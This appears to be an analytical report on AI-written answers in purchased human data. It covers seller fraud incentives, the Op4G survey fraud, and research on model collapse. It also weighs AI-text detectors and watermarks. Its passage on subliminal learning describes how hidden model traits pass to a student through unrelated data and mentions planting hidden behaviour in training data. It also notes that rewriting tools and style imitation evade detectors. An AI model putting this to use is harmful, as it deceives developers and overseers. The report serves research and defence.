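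When a deadline is close, a seller can gain more by cheating than the penalty takes away. Suppose the seller is 200 answers short and would owe a $2,000 fee for late delivery. Using AI saves $1,080 on the answers and avoids the fee, for a total gain of $3,080. If the only penalty is redoing the answers for $1,200, the seller profits from cheating even when detection is certain, unless the buyer can also claim the late fee afterwards.

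Deliberately replacing 200 answers is still a poor way for a seller to make money. Reviewing every answer in the order at $1 each costs $10,000, so a seller that skips the review saves more than nine times as much as one that secretly replaces 2% of the answers. Skipping the review also requires no false accounts or accomplices, because the four workers who use chatbots submit the 200 answers themselves and nobody checks them. If the buyer finds these answers and the seller only has to redo them, the seller still profits from having skipped the review. If the seller would have to give a full refund, skipping the review is profitable when the chance of detection is below 10%, compared with 1.1% for deliberate replacement.

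This suggests that when a small share of a dataset is AI-generated, the cause is more often neglected checking than a seller's plan. The conclusion depends on the cost of the review. If the seller would otherwise have checked only 500 answers, skipping the review saves just $500, and replacing 200 answers with AI-generated ones is more profitable. But a seller willing to commit fraud has little reason to replace only 2% of the answers.

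### The Op4G and Slice fraud

The best-documented case of a seller mixing fabricated responses with genuine ones comes from market research. Op4G, a New Hampshire company, and Slice MR, which grew out of it, sold survey responses that they had paid people to fake. Those people filled in the surveys without AI.

The founders of Op4G ("Opinions for Good") set up the company in 2010 to pay people for taking surveys, with part of each payment going to a charity the participant chose. It kept a panel of potential participants and sold their answers to clients. According to the *Plea Agreement* (2025) of Ryan Stoudt in the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, three of its leaders, Frank Hayden, Frank Nappo and Daniel Harriman, agreed in about 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating data. Stoudt, a sales executive, joined them shortly afterwards. They called the fabricated data "trade".

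They recruited employees, relatives and friends to produce it by taking the same surveys again and again while posing as different people. They called the recruits "ants" and the group the "ant farm". The ants lived in the United States, Serbia, India, Brazil and elsewhere, and the company paid them for each survey. Each ant had an ID number and a tab in spreadsheets that the organisers circulated. The tab contained separate links that let the ant enter the same survey many times. The organisers sometimes mixed the results with answers from real participants, which they called "scrambling the eggs".

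Clients discarded surveys finished too quickly or sent repeatedly from one internet address, and they used screening questions to exclude people outside the target group. But the seller understood these checks and could prepare for them. *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, lists instructions on how to answer the screening questions, how long to stay on a survey and how to hide an internet address with a virtual private network.

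An email that Stoudt sent on 17 March 2020 described a survey for adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who took biologic medication. It paid $6, and the email listed 10,000 completed surveys. Stoudt had tried the survey and thought it would take two or three minutes. He noted at the top of the email that there were no open-ended questions. He did not explain why that mattered, but written answers take longer and give a client much more to compare than ticked boxes do, so one person's writing may be recognisable across many supposed patients.

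In about 2018 the conspirators began moving the operation to Slice. According to Stoudt's plea agreement, fabricated data helped generate about 90% of the two companies' revenue over the last six years, and they billed clients more than $10 million between 2014 and the beginning of 2025 for work that contained such data. The share of false responses could be lower than 90%, since orders with fabricated data could also contain genuine responses. Still, the figures fit the expectation that a seller who cheats on purpose will cheat on a large scale.

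An insider exposed the fraud at Op4G. Kristen Tripphahn joined the company as chief operating officer in February 2022 and has written that she discovered the fraud six months later, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers*. By then the fabrication had been going on for about eight years. Op4G closed in or about 2022, but billing for tainted work continued until early 2025.

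Prosecutors announced charges against eight people in April 2025. Hayden pleaded guilty on 2 February 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, followed by Harriman on 24 February and Stoudt in early March, according to *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire. Nappo has also pleaded guilty, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, and Stoudt accepted shared liability for at least $9.5 million in restitution. The judge had scheduled sentencing for Hayden, Harriman and Stoudt in May and June 2026. Retraction Watch's August account mentions guilty pleas but no sentences, and none appears to have become public since.

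The prosecution had emails, invoices and spreadsheets in which the conspirators discussed the scheme. Wire fraud requires proof that a defendant knowingly took part and intended to defraud. A seller that had only stopped checking its workers would have left far less evidence of intent, and might not have committed wire fraud. A seller that used AI instead of ants would also need fewer people, which would leave fewer emails to find and fewer insiders who might report it.

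Investigators allege at least 64 victims, including Google, Seattle Children's Hospital and several universities. Some of them were sellers themselves. In *Fraud, Trust, and the Future of Research*, the research firm CMB acknowledges that prosecutors named it as a victim and that it had to contact its clients about data that might be affected. CMB found that only a very small part of its total sample was potentially involved, and says every project had gone through strict fraud checks. Its clients could have received fabricated answers without dealing with Op4G or Slice.

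David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, hired Op4G in 2020 for a mindfulness survey funded by the US National Institutes of Health. He was preparing several papers when he learned of the indictment. He called the FBI agent on the case, who told him that not all of the company's data was fake but that there was no way to know how badly his own was affected. Victorson, who told Retraction Watch that the experience "took years off our lives," discarded all of his data, including any genuine answers, and collected it again.

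The main findings held up in the new data, with slightly different numbers. Either his original survey contained few false answers, or the ants had answered much as real participants would. In either case, the results would not have looked implausible enough to warn him. Other researchers had already published their results. In June 2026 a journal retracted a 2023 study of social media and young adults with cancer at its authors' request. They could not establish that they had received fraudulent data, but they no longer had confidence in their conclusions.

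## What a small AI-made share does to a trained model

A developer that trains a model on 10,000 example answers, 200 of them AI-made, probably could not measure the difference. Warnings that a little AI-made text can ruin a model come from research on model collapse, most of which concerns much larger shares or many rounds of training. A few per cent can do more harm in ratings and test sets, or when the AI-made items are all in one small part of the data.

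### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline of a series of models when each one trains on the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a series in which the first model trains on human text and generates a new dataset of the same size. The second trains only on that dataset and generates another, and so on.

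Rare content disappears first. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 mentions an unusual side effect of a drug, and that a model has learned this frequency exactly. If it generates 10,000 answers, the chance that none of them mentions the side effect is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If that happens, the next model isn't trained on the side effect and can't recover it. In the simplest mathematical version, this continues until the models can produce only one output. Real models lose information faster because they can't represent the data perfectly and their training is also imperfect.

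Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on real text, then trained each later version on text from its predecessor. The later versions predicted real text less well and sometimes wrote things that the first version would never have produced. But when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, performance fell only slightly. A delivery that is 98% human is much further from collapse than that 10% mix, and a developer who trains on it once completes only one round.

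### Whether 1% is enough

The best-known claim about small shares comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports their figure as 0.1%, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the general warning.

The proof concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by giving a weight to each of d input features. A fraction p of the n training examples is synthetic. Those examples follow the wrong weights, so their errors point in a consistent direction and don't cancel out. In the simplest case, when n is much larger than d, the error on real data is approximately

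σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the random noise in the labels and c² is the average squared gap between the synthetic answers and the real ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, as long as the synthetic share stays the same. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse because, beyond some point, a larger dataset stops helping.

The result is correct but much less alarming than it sounds, because the second term is tiny when p is small. When p is 2%, the term is 0.0004c², or 1/2,500 of its value for purely synthetic data. If σ² and c² are equal, ordinary error exceeds the second term until the developer has 2,500 examples per feature. When p is 0.1%, the second term is a millionth of c².

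These numbers come from linear regressions, so they are only a rough guide to language models. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models, which are small, early language models, on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that came from more data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but they did not report seeing that in this experiment.

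### Keeping the real data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on short stories. Error rose from round to round when each round's synthetic stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the synthetic stories were added to everything collected so far. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not humans wrote it.

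They also proved a limit for linear regression. Round i adds error in proportion to 1/i², since each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The total error therefore stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model, however many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other statistical models. In an image model, however, error still rose slowly even when the data was kept, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

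This is consistent with Dohmatob and colleagues, who use "collapse" to mean that error stops falling. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean that error grows out of control, and the first can happen without the second. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They argue that adding to old data is closer to what developers do than replacing it, since existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They expect models to lose some rare content, though they are unsure how much, and they do not expect catastrophic failure.

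This verdict is not fully independent, because two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2024 experiments. It also concerns pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which uses text from the web. Developers mostly use purchased human data at later stages, and a developer that orders answers on a new subject may have no older human answers to keep. Lacking older answers hardly matters when the AI-made share is 2%, because the delivery itself contains 9,800 human answers.

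### Replacing human data step by step

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested something closer to the buyer's situation. They used eight human-written datasets, four for fact verification (deciding whether a text supports a claim) and four for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 generated a synthetic version of each dataset from the same source texts, with a few human examples to follow. The researchers then trained Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on mixtures of the same total size with increasing shares of synthetic items. They tested every version on human-made questions.

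On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until about 90% of the training data was synthetic, then fell sharply between 90% and 100%. The researchers tested that last range more closely, using 5,000 training items for most datasets. Models trained on 97.5% synthetic data, with only 125 human items in a set of 5,000, did reliably better than models trained on synthetic data alone. On WANLI, a fact-verification dataset, adding 200 human items helped as much as adding about 17,000 synthetic ones. The overall pattern also held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic data, and when the researchers trained other models.

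If replacing 90% of the human items lowers a model's performance only slightly, replacing 2% should have almost no effect on tasks like these. A developer could not expect to discover the 200 AI answers from a drop in its model's performance.

Given the same finding, the developer may not have needed to buy 10,000 human answers. At the prices in the invented order, it could have bought 1,000 human answers and generated the other 9,000 for a total of $15,400 instead of $100,000. But that plan relies heavily on the 1,000 being human. If a third of them were AI-made, roughly the 2023 estimate for summaries on Prolific, the human part of the training set would shrink from 10% to under 7%, close to the range where Ashok and May saw performance drop.

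Ashok and May's results may not carry over to all purchased writing. Every synthetic item drew on a source text, which kept the model close to real material, and most of the tasks had answers that a researcher could check. They cite earlier work in which synthetic data was less useful for more subjective classification. But today's models write much better answers than GPT-3.5 did, so a small AI-made share probably harms performance even less.

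### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model may also pick up another model's habits from data with no visible connection to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then sometimes names cats as its favourite animal, although it never saw the instruction.

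A likely explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. If the student started as a copy of the same base model, training it to reproduce those numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other habits. Much of the signal is in the few places where teachers with different traits would pick different numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving those places out of training removes most of the effect.

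In the original experiments, the student picked up the teacher's trait only if the two shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the same with two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured cats, Qwen named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared base model. They trained many students on number lists and compared them with control students whose teachers had no favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% of students beat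 every control, and their median increase was 2.5 points. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

A contractor who used ChatGPT could meet the original condition on an OpenAI project, if the model in training came from the same base as the chatbot, but not on a Google project. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to purchased answers. A teacher model that had learned to count letters wrote 11,000 answers to general instructions, and the researchers removed anything related to counting or spelling. They then trained a student model with the same base on the rest, and its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% with a different training set-up.

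All 11,000 of those answers came from the teacher, whereas the developer in the invented order has only 200 AI answers among 9,800 human ones. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that demonstrations usually require tens of thousands of examples, and that repeating a smaller set is much less effective. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) used 7,500 number lists per model, and the average effect ranged from roughly nothing in one model to 9 percentage points in another. Nief and colleagues found that the effect usually disappeared when they changed the instructions that precede each conversation. It also disappeared when they updated the whole model instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did get transfer when updating the whole model.

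Subliminal learning from 200 answers therefore seems unlikely. It becomes more plausible if most of a large delivery comes from one chatbot. Reading the answers would not expose it, and Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard data audits would miss the signal. The signal might remain even if a worker reworded the chatbot's answers, since Yanagisawa and colleagues cite research in which it survived faithful paraphrasing. A saboteur could also plant a hidden behaviour in the training data, but that is a different threat from a worker using a chatbot to save time.

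### Variety, taste and false baselines

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that even a single round of training can reduce variety, because generated text tends to leave out rare content. If the 200 AI answers were spread evenly over the delivery, the developer would lose about one in fifty unusual human answers.

The AI-written answers may well be spread unevenly. Workers have more reason to use a chatbot for difficult questions, and few workers may be available for an unusual subject. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 answers are about farming in East Africa, that eight workers wrote them, and that all four chatbot users are in this group. Then AI wrote half of the answers on that subject, even though α for the delivery is still 2%. A model trained on them could become worse at questions about East African farming without much change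 in its average score. Schaeffer and colleagues note more generally that average error can hide growing error on rare cases. A buyer who cares about an unusual subject or language needs to know α for that part of the delivery.

AI-made preference rankings may record a model's biases instead of people's preferences. Developers commonly use rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then train the main model to score well on it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that using language models to score or filter data introduces biases specific to those models.

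Suppose that people have no preference between long and short answers of equal quality, while a chatbot picks the long one 90% of the time. If a chatbot made 2% of 10,000 such comparisons, the long answer would win

0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 90% = 50.8%

of the time. Chance alone typically moves the result by about half a percentage point, so the developer would have trouble noticing the tilt. With a chatbot making 30% of the comparisons, the long answer would win 62% of the time, and the main model would learn to write at length to please people who don't care. Workers who click at random do a different kind of damage. They make real preferences look weaker, but they do not create a preference for long answers.

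Test sets are more sensitive to AI-generated answers than training sets because they are often small, so there is less other data to dilute the errors. Developers use test sets to compare a model's score with a human baseline, the score that people get on the same test. Suppose ten workers answer 50 questions each. Nine work honestly and average 60%, while the tenth uses a chatbot and scores 90%. The human baseline is then 63%. A model that scores 62% has beaten the honest workers' average, but the developer will conclude that it still does worse than people.

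An AI-made share of 10% can mean that one worker out of ten is dishonest, and that worker could have written much of a small test. A low average across a supplier's work therefore gives little assurance about such a test. If a chatbot wrote the answer key, a related model can also get credit for repeating the chatbot's errors.

### When the AI answer is better

A seller could argue that the buyer has lost nothing of value, because tired people write bad answers and a good chatbot's answer may be clearer and more accurate than the one it replaced. Ashok and May's data gives this argument some support. In the fact-verification dataset FEVER, about 20% of the human-written claims were duplicates, compared with 5.5% of the synthetic ones. In the question-answering datasets, people tended to ask about the beginning of the text, perhaps because they hadn't read much further, while GPT-3.5 used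 more of the text.

On this view, the developer can legitimately complain about the lack of disclosure and the price, but not about damage to the model. It overpaid by $1,880 for the 200 answers, which would have cost $120 to generate.

This argument is largely persuasive for example answers when the AI-made share is small. It is weaker for a large share, because Ashok and May found that synthetic data trained worse models even where it was more varied than the human data. Answers that look better individually can still be less useful as a set. The argument also fails for preference rankings and human baselines. A tired person's preference is still evidence of what people like, and a chatbot's higher test score doesn't measure how well people do.

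Disclosure would also be useful for example answers. If the seller had marked the 200 as AI-made, the developer could have checked them for a chatbot's usual mistakes, kept the good ones and refused to pay $10 each for them.

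## Testing a single text

If the seller has not marked which answers are AI-made, the buyer can run each one through a detector. The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing, and they catch nearly everything a chatbot writes from a simple prompt. They miss more when a worker asks the chatbot to imitate a particular person's style. When few of the answers are AI-made, a large share of the flagged answers can be human-written even if the false positive rate is low.

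### Trained classifiers

Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. The developer collects human and AI texts, often on the same subjects, and trains a model to tell them apart. The buyer needs only the text and a small fee. At the average prices reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), checking 10,000 passages would cost about $230 to $570, depending on the detector.

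A classifier learns from text by particular models on particular subjects, and may do badly on others. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 text failed to recognise text from ChatGPT. Another, trained on writing from 10 subject areas and 27 models, still did poorly on text from a new model in a new subject area. Companies that sell detectors retrain them to keep up, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

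### Scores based on predictability

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and chatbots tend to choose words with high probabilities, while people choose unlikely words more often. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used method, turns this into a score:

score = (L − E) / s

L is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to the words in the text. E is what that sum would be, on average, if the model had picked each word itself, and s is the standard deviation of that sum. A high score suggests that AI wrote the text.

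The buyer needs a language model for scoring but no training data. The method works best when the scoring model also wrote the text, but a buyer rarely knows which chatbot a worker used. Mao and colleagues cite early results for DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, with the model GPT-J doing the scoring. DetectGPT's AUC, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, was 0.92 on text from GPT-J and only 0.6 on text from GPT-2. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

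Small edits also make detectors much less reliable. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, built a benchmark called SHIELD from 87,500 human documents and versions of them rephrased by seven open models. They object to AUC because it counts detections made at false positive rates nobody would accept. SHIELD instead halves the weight of a result for every five percentage points of false positives. It also lowers a detector's score if its false positive rate varies between situations, since a buyer has to choose one threshold and keep it. Of SHIELD's seven categories, explanations in the style of Reddit answers are probably the closest to purchased answers. In that category, a detector called Binoculars had the highest AUC but the lowest combined SHIELD score.

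Ayoobi and colleagues then replaced random words with others that fitted the context. The combined scores of six predictability-based detectors fell by 41% to 97%, about 80% on average. RADAR, a trained classifier, did better after the changes. SHIELD included no commercial detectors and only small open models, so its results are better evidence of the weakness of predictability-based detection than of how well the products a buyer would use perform.

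### What a statistical guarantee covers

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, built a detector with a limit on its false positive rate. They trained a language model to produce scores that separate human from AI text, then compared each new text with a reference collection of human writing:

p = (1 + number of reference texts with a higher score) / (1 + number of reference texts)

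If 49 of 9,999 reference texts score higher, p is 0.5%. A buyer who has set the limit at 1% would flag the text.

Given enough reference texts, the detector is guaranteed to flag no more than the chosen percentage of human texts. This guarantee applies to human writing of the same kind as the reference texts, which come from eight areas, including medicine, news and user reviews. A buyer of answers to chatbot prompts would need a reference collection of similar answers known to be human-written. The guarantee does not limit how many AI texts the detector misses, and a 1% limit on flagged human texts does not mean that a flagged text is 99% likely to be AI-generated.

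With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the detector caught between 83% and 99% of AI texts in the eight areas. On RAID, an outside benchmark, it wrongly flagged 0.7% of human texts but caught only 45% of GPT-4 texts. Raising the limit to 5% increased the share of GPT-4 texts it caught to 78%. At a limit of 10%, it wrongly flagged 12.7% of RAID's human texts, so it slightly exceeded the limit on unfamiliar writing.

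### Watermarks and marking laws

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the company running a model adds to its choice of words. In a simple version, a secret key marks half of the possible next words as favoured at each step, and the model picks favoured words more often than it otherwise would. A person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word answer, and 140 would be too many to plausibly be chance. In a 20-word answer, the same proportion is 14, and a person would use at least 14 favoured words by chance about 6% of the time.

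To check an answer for a watermark, the buyer needs the key or a checking service from the company that holds it. Zhou and colleagues note that companies often keep the necessary details private. A watermark identifies only that company's models, and paraphrasing can remove it, so its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the answer.

The EU and China have laws that require some AI output to be marked. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text to mark it in a machine-readable form where technically feasible, but exempts systems that only help with standard editing. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2026, and the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden labels in file metadata, and it forbids removing them maliciously.

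These rules do little to help a buyer check text submitted through a task form. Pasting an answer as plain text removes its metadata, and the worker can leave out or delete a visible label. A watermark in the choice of words survives copying, but it helps only if the chatbot used one and the buyer has a way to check for it.

### How accurate the leading detectors are

Companies that sell detectors advertise almost perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on AI text, and that GPTZero claims 99.76% accuracy with a 0.08% false positive rate. Independent tests support the low false positive rates better than they support the claims about detecting AI text.

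The most relevant evidence on false positives comes from admissions essays of 250 to 500 words, about the length of many purchased answers. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran detectors on essays that applicants to a US master's programme had submitted before they could have used ChatGPT. GPTZero, at its high-confidence setting, labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of them as AI-written, depending on the year, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%.

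Jabarian and Imas compared detectors at fixed false positive rates, using 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching texts from four models that were current in mid-2025. With false positives capped at 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector that still caught AI text reliably. GPTZero and Originality.ai did much better with the cap at 1%. An older open-source classifier missed most AI text even at the loosest cap. With the cap at 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most models, but 1,992 human passages are too few to confirm such a low false positive rate. A detector meets that cap on this sample only if it flags none of the human passages, and even then its true rate could be well above 0.01%.

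Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, some from a short prompt and others after being given five passages by a particular author and told to imitate them.

| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed, simple prompt | AI text missed, imitated style | AI text missed, imitated scientific style |
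|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages that Gemini wrote in an imitated style, in a sample of only 33. This is a serious gap for a buyer of expert answers, because a worker who has honestly written five of 50 answers can have a model imitate them to produce the other 45.

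Detectors also disagree about real text of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases only Pangram labelled the article AI. A buyer who acts only when both detectors label a text AI will probably make fewer false accusations but miss more AI-generated text.

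### Short, reworded and polished answers

Short texts give a detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words, and Originality.ai did not score some of them. On product reviews of that length, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human-written ones and GPTZero 3%. GPTZero also missed up to 13% of the AI-written reviews, depending on the model, while Pangram missed no more than 1.5%.

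Some software rewrites AI text to get past detectors. After Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one such product, StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram's results changed little. Buyers can learn less from independent tests about how well detectors catch AI text that a person has edited by hand. Epoch AI did not test this, and SHIELD's random word changes are only a rough substitute for human editing.

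Detectors can also flag a person's own text after AI has polished it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reports that five detectors, two of them commercial, all labelled some polished human reviews as AI-generated. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai flagged 88% of the human articles that two of the models had lightly polished. By design, GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten, so a buyer who permits grammar tools but treats that label as a violation would be accusing people of something it allows.

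GPTZero and Pangram can also label a text "mixed". Counting this label as AI use would catch more partial use, but it would also raise the false positive rate. In the old admissions essays, Pangram's false positive rate rose from at most 0.1% to between 1.4% and 2.8% when "mixed" was counted.

Many workers write in a second language, and Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that detectors were biased against non-native English writers. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had submitted English test scores, which is good evidence that the leading detectors have improved. But applicants to a competitive master's programme write better English than many people, so a buyer should still test the detector on old writing by people like its own workers.

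### Why one accusation in three can be wrong

With a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, the detector in the invented order flags 180 AI answers and 98 human ones, so 35% of its 278 accusations are wrong. In general, if t is the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the wrong share is

(1 − α)f / [αt + (1 − α)f]

The 1% rate is the share of human answers that the detector flags, so a low rate doesn't by itself make accusations reliable. The person accused wants to know what share of flagged answers are human, which also depends on α. With α at 30%, the same detector would flag 2,700 AI answers and 70 human ones, so fewer than 3% of the accusations would be wrong.

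A lower false positive rate helps just as much. At 0.1%, roughly what Isley and colleagues measured, the detector would flag about 10 human answers along with the 180 AI ones, and about 5% of accusations would be wrong. But the buyer can't be sure of getting that rate on its own data. Epoch AI found no false positives in 495 passages, but a detector with a true rate of 0.6% would get the same result about one time in twenty. At that rate, the detector would flag 59 of the 9,800 human answers, and about a quarter of the accusations would be wrong.

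Accusing a worker over one flagged answer is especially risky. At a 1% false positive rate, an honest worker who writes 50 answers has about a 40% chance of having at least one flagged, if the errors are independent. That would affect about 77 of the 196 honest workers. Each of the four chatbot users would have about 45 flagged answers, which is much stronger evidence but still not proof, because errors may not be independent. A person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could be flagged repeatedly.

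The true positive rate may also be lower than in published tests. If the seller has already run the same detector and removed the answers it flagged, any AI answers that remain are ones it missed. A worker can also reword an AI answer until a public detector no longer flags it. In either case, a clean result from that detector is very weak evidence that a person wrote the answer.

### Human reviewers

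Some people are very good at recognising AI writing, but most are not. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked reviewers to judge English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written. Four reviewers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing were confident in their answers, but they caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing.

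Five people who often used chatbots for writing did far better, without training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. It remained accurate when the researchers paraphrased the AI text or instructed the model to make it sound more human. Of the automatic detectors tested, only Pangram did about as well.

The experts noticed words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", along with formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that people repeat "says" where a chatbot switches to "notes" or "explains". The non-experts often relied on the wrong signs, taking any fancy word or neutral tone as evidence of AI and correct grammar as evidence of a human.

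A single expert is much less reliable than the group. One caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% when the researchers switched to a newer model, o1-pro. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one round. The AI articles came from 2024 models, and reviewers who rely on words those models overused may do worse with text from current models.

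Experience reading applications is no substitute for experience with chatbots. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays, about half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. The officers' AUC was 0.70, measured against GPTZero's labels because nobody knew for certain who wrote the essays. The results imply that the officers flagged about 70% of the AI essays and a third of the human ones. At those rates, the developer in the invented order would get about 140 correct accusations and more than 3,000 false ones.

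Russell and colleagues paid $2 per judgement, so a panel of five costs $10 per text. A panel reading all 10,000 answers would cost $100,000, as much as the order itself. Reading only the 278 flagged answers would cost $2,780 and could clear many of the 98 human answers among them, but it would not find AI answers that the detector had missed.

### Why sellers disagree about detectors

The instructions for reviewers on OpenAI projects forbid detectors because they are unreliable, while Landymore reports that Scale AI advised supervisors to use one called ZeroGPT (a different product from GPTZero). Neither seller has published a fuller explanation, but the two were probably solving different problems. Scale's supervisors had a lot of spam to sort through, and even a poor detector can help decide what to read first, whereas the reviewers on OpenAI projects were making judgements that could lead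 to people losing their jobs.

A false accusation can cost workers money even if they aren't dismissed. Under its *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy*, Handshake suspends all payment for a piece of work when it believes someone used a language model to produce it. The worker may get a chance to provide evidence, and must keep drafts and notes for at least 90 days after delivery. If Handshake decides against the worker, it pays nothing for the work or the time spent on it.

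A complete ban on detectors is now hard to justify. The best ones make fewer mistakes than most people do, and reviewers who can't use them must rely on their own judgement, which can be much less accurate. It makes more sense to use detectors to select answers for closer review, and to require other evidence before withholding anyone's pay.

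## Estimating the AI-made share of a whole delivery

A buyer can estimate the AI-made share of a delivery without knowing which answers AI wrote. In the invented order, the detector flags 278 of the 10,000 answers, and the buyer can't tell the 180 AI answers among them from the 98 human ones. But if the buyer knows that the detector flags 1% of human writing, they can estimate how many flags are mistakes and subtract that number. The buyer needs an accurate rate, because when the true share is 2%, a small error in the rate can make the share look like zero.

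### Correcting the count

Some flags are AI answers that the detector caught, and the rest are human answers that it got wrong. If r is the fraction of the delivery that the detector flags, t its true positive rate and f its false positive rate, then

r = αt + (1 − α)f

and solving for α gives

α = (r − f) / (t − f)

In the invented order this is (2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 2%, which is correct. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper about screening tests. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) uses it to estimate how many scientific preprints are LLM-generated. That study measured the false positive rate on papers from 2020 to 2022 and assumed that its detectors missed nothing. The same assumption here would lower the estimate from 2% to 1.8%.

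An error in the true positive rate makes the estimated share too high or too low. If the detector catches only 75% of AI answers, the 278 flags imply a share of 2.4%, and if it catches half, 3.6%. An error in the false positive rate is worse, because it can make a small AI share appear where there is none or hide a real one. If the detector flags 2% of this delivery's human answers instead of 1%, α is about 0.9%. If it flags 2.78% of them, all 278 flags could be mistakes and the delivery could be entirely human.

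The same errors have little effect on the estimate when the AI-made share is large. If α were 30%, the detector would flag 2,770 answers, and the estimate would stay close to 30% whichever false positive rate the buyer used.

| False positive rate | α implied by 278 flags | α implied by 2,770 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 30.4% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
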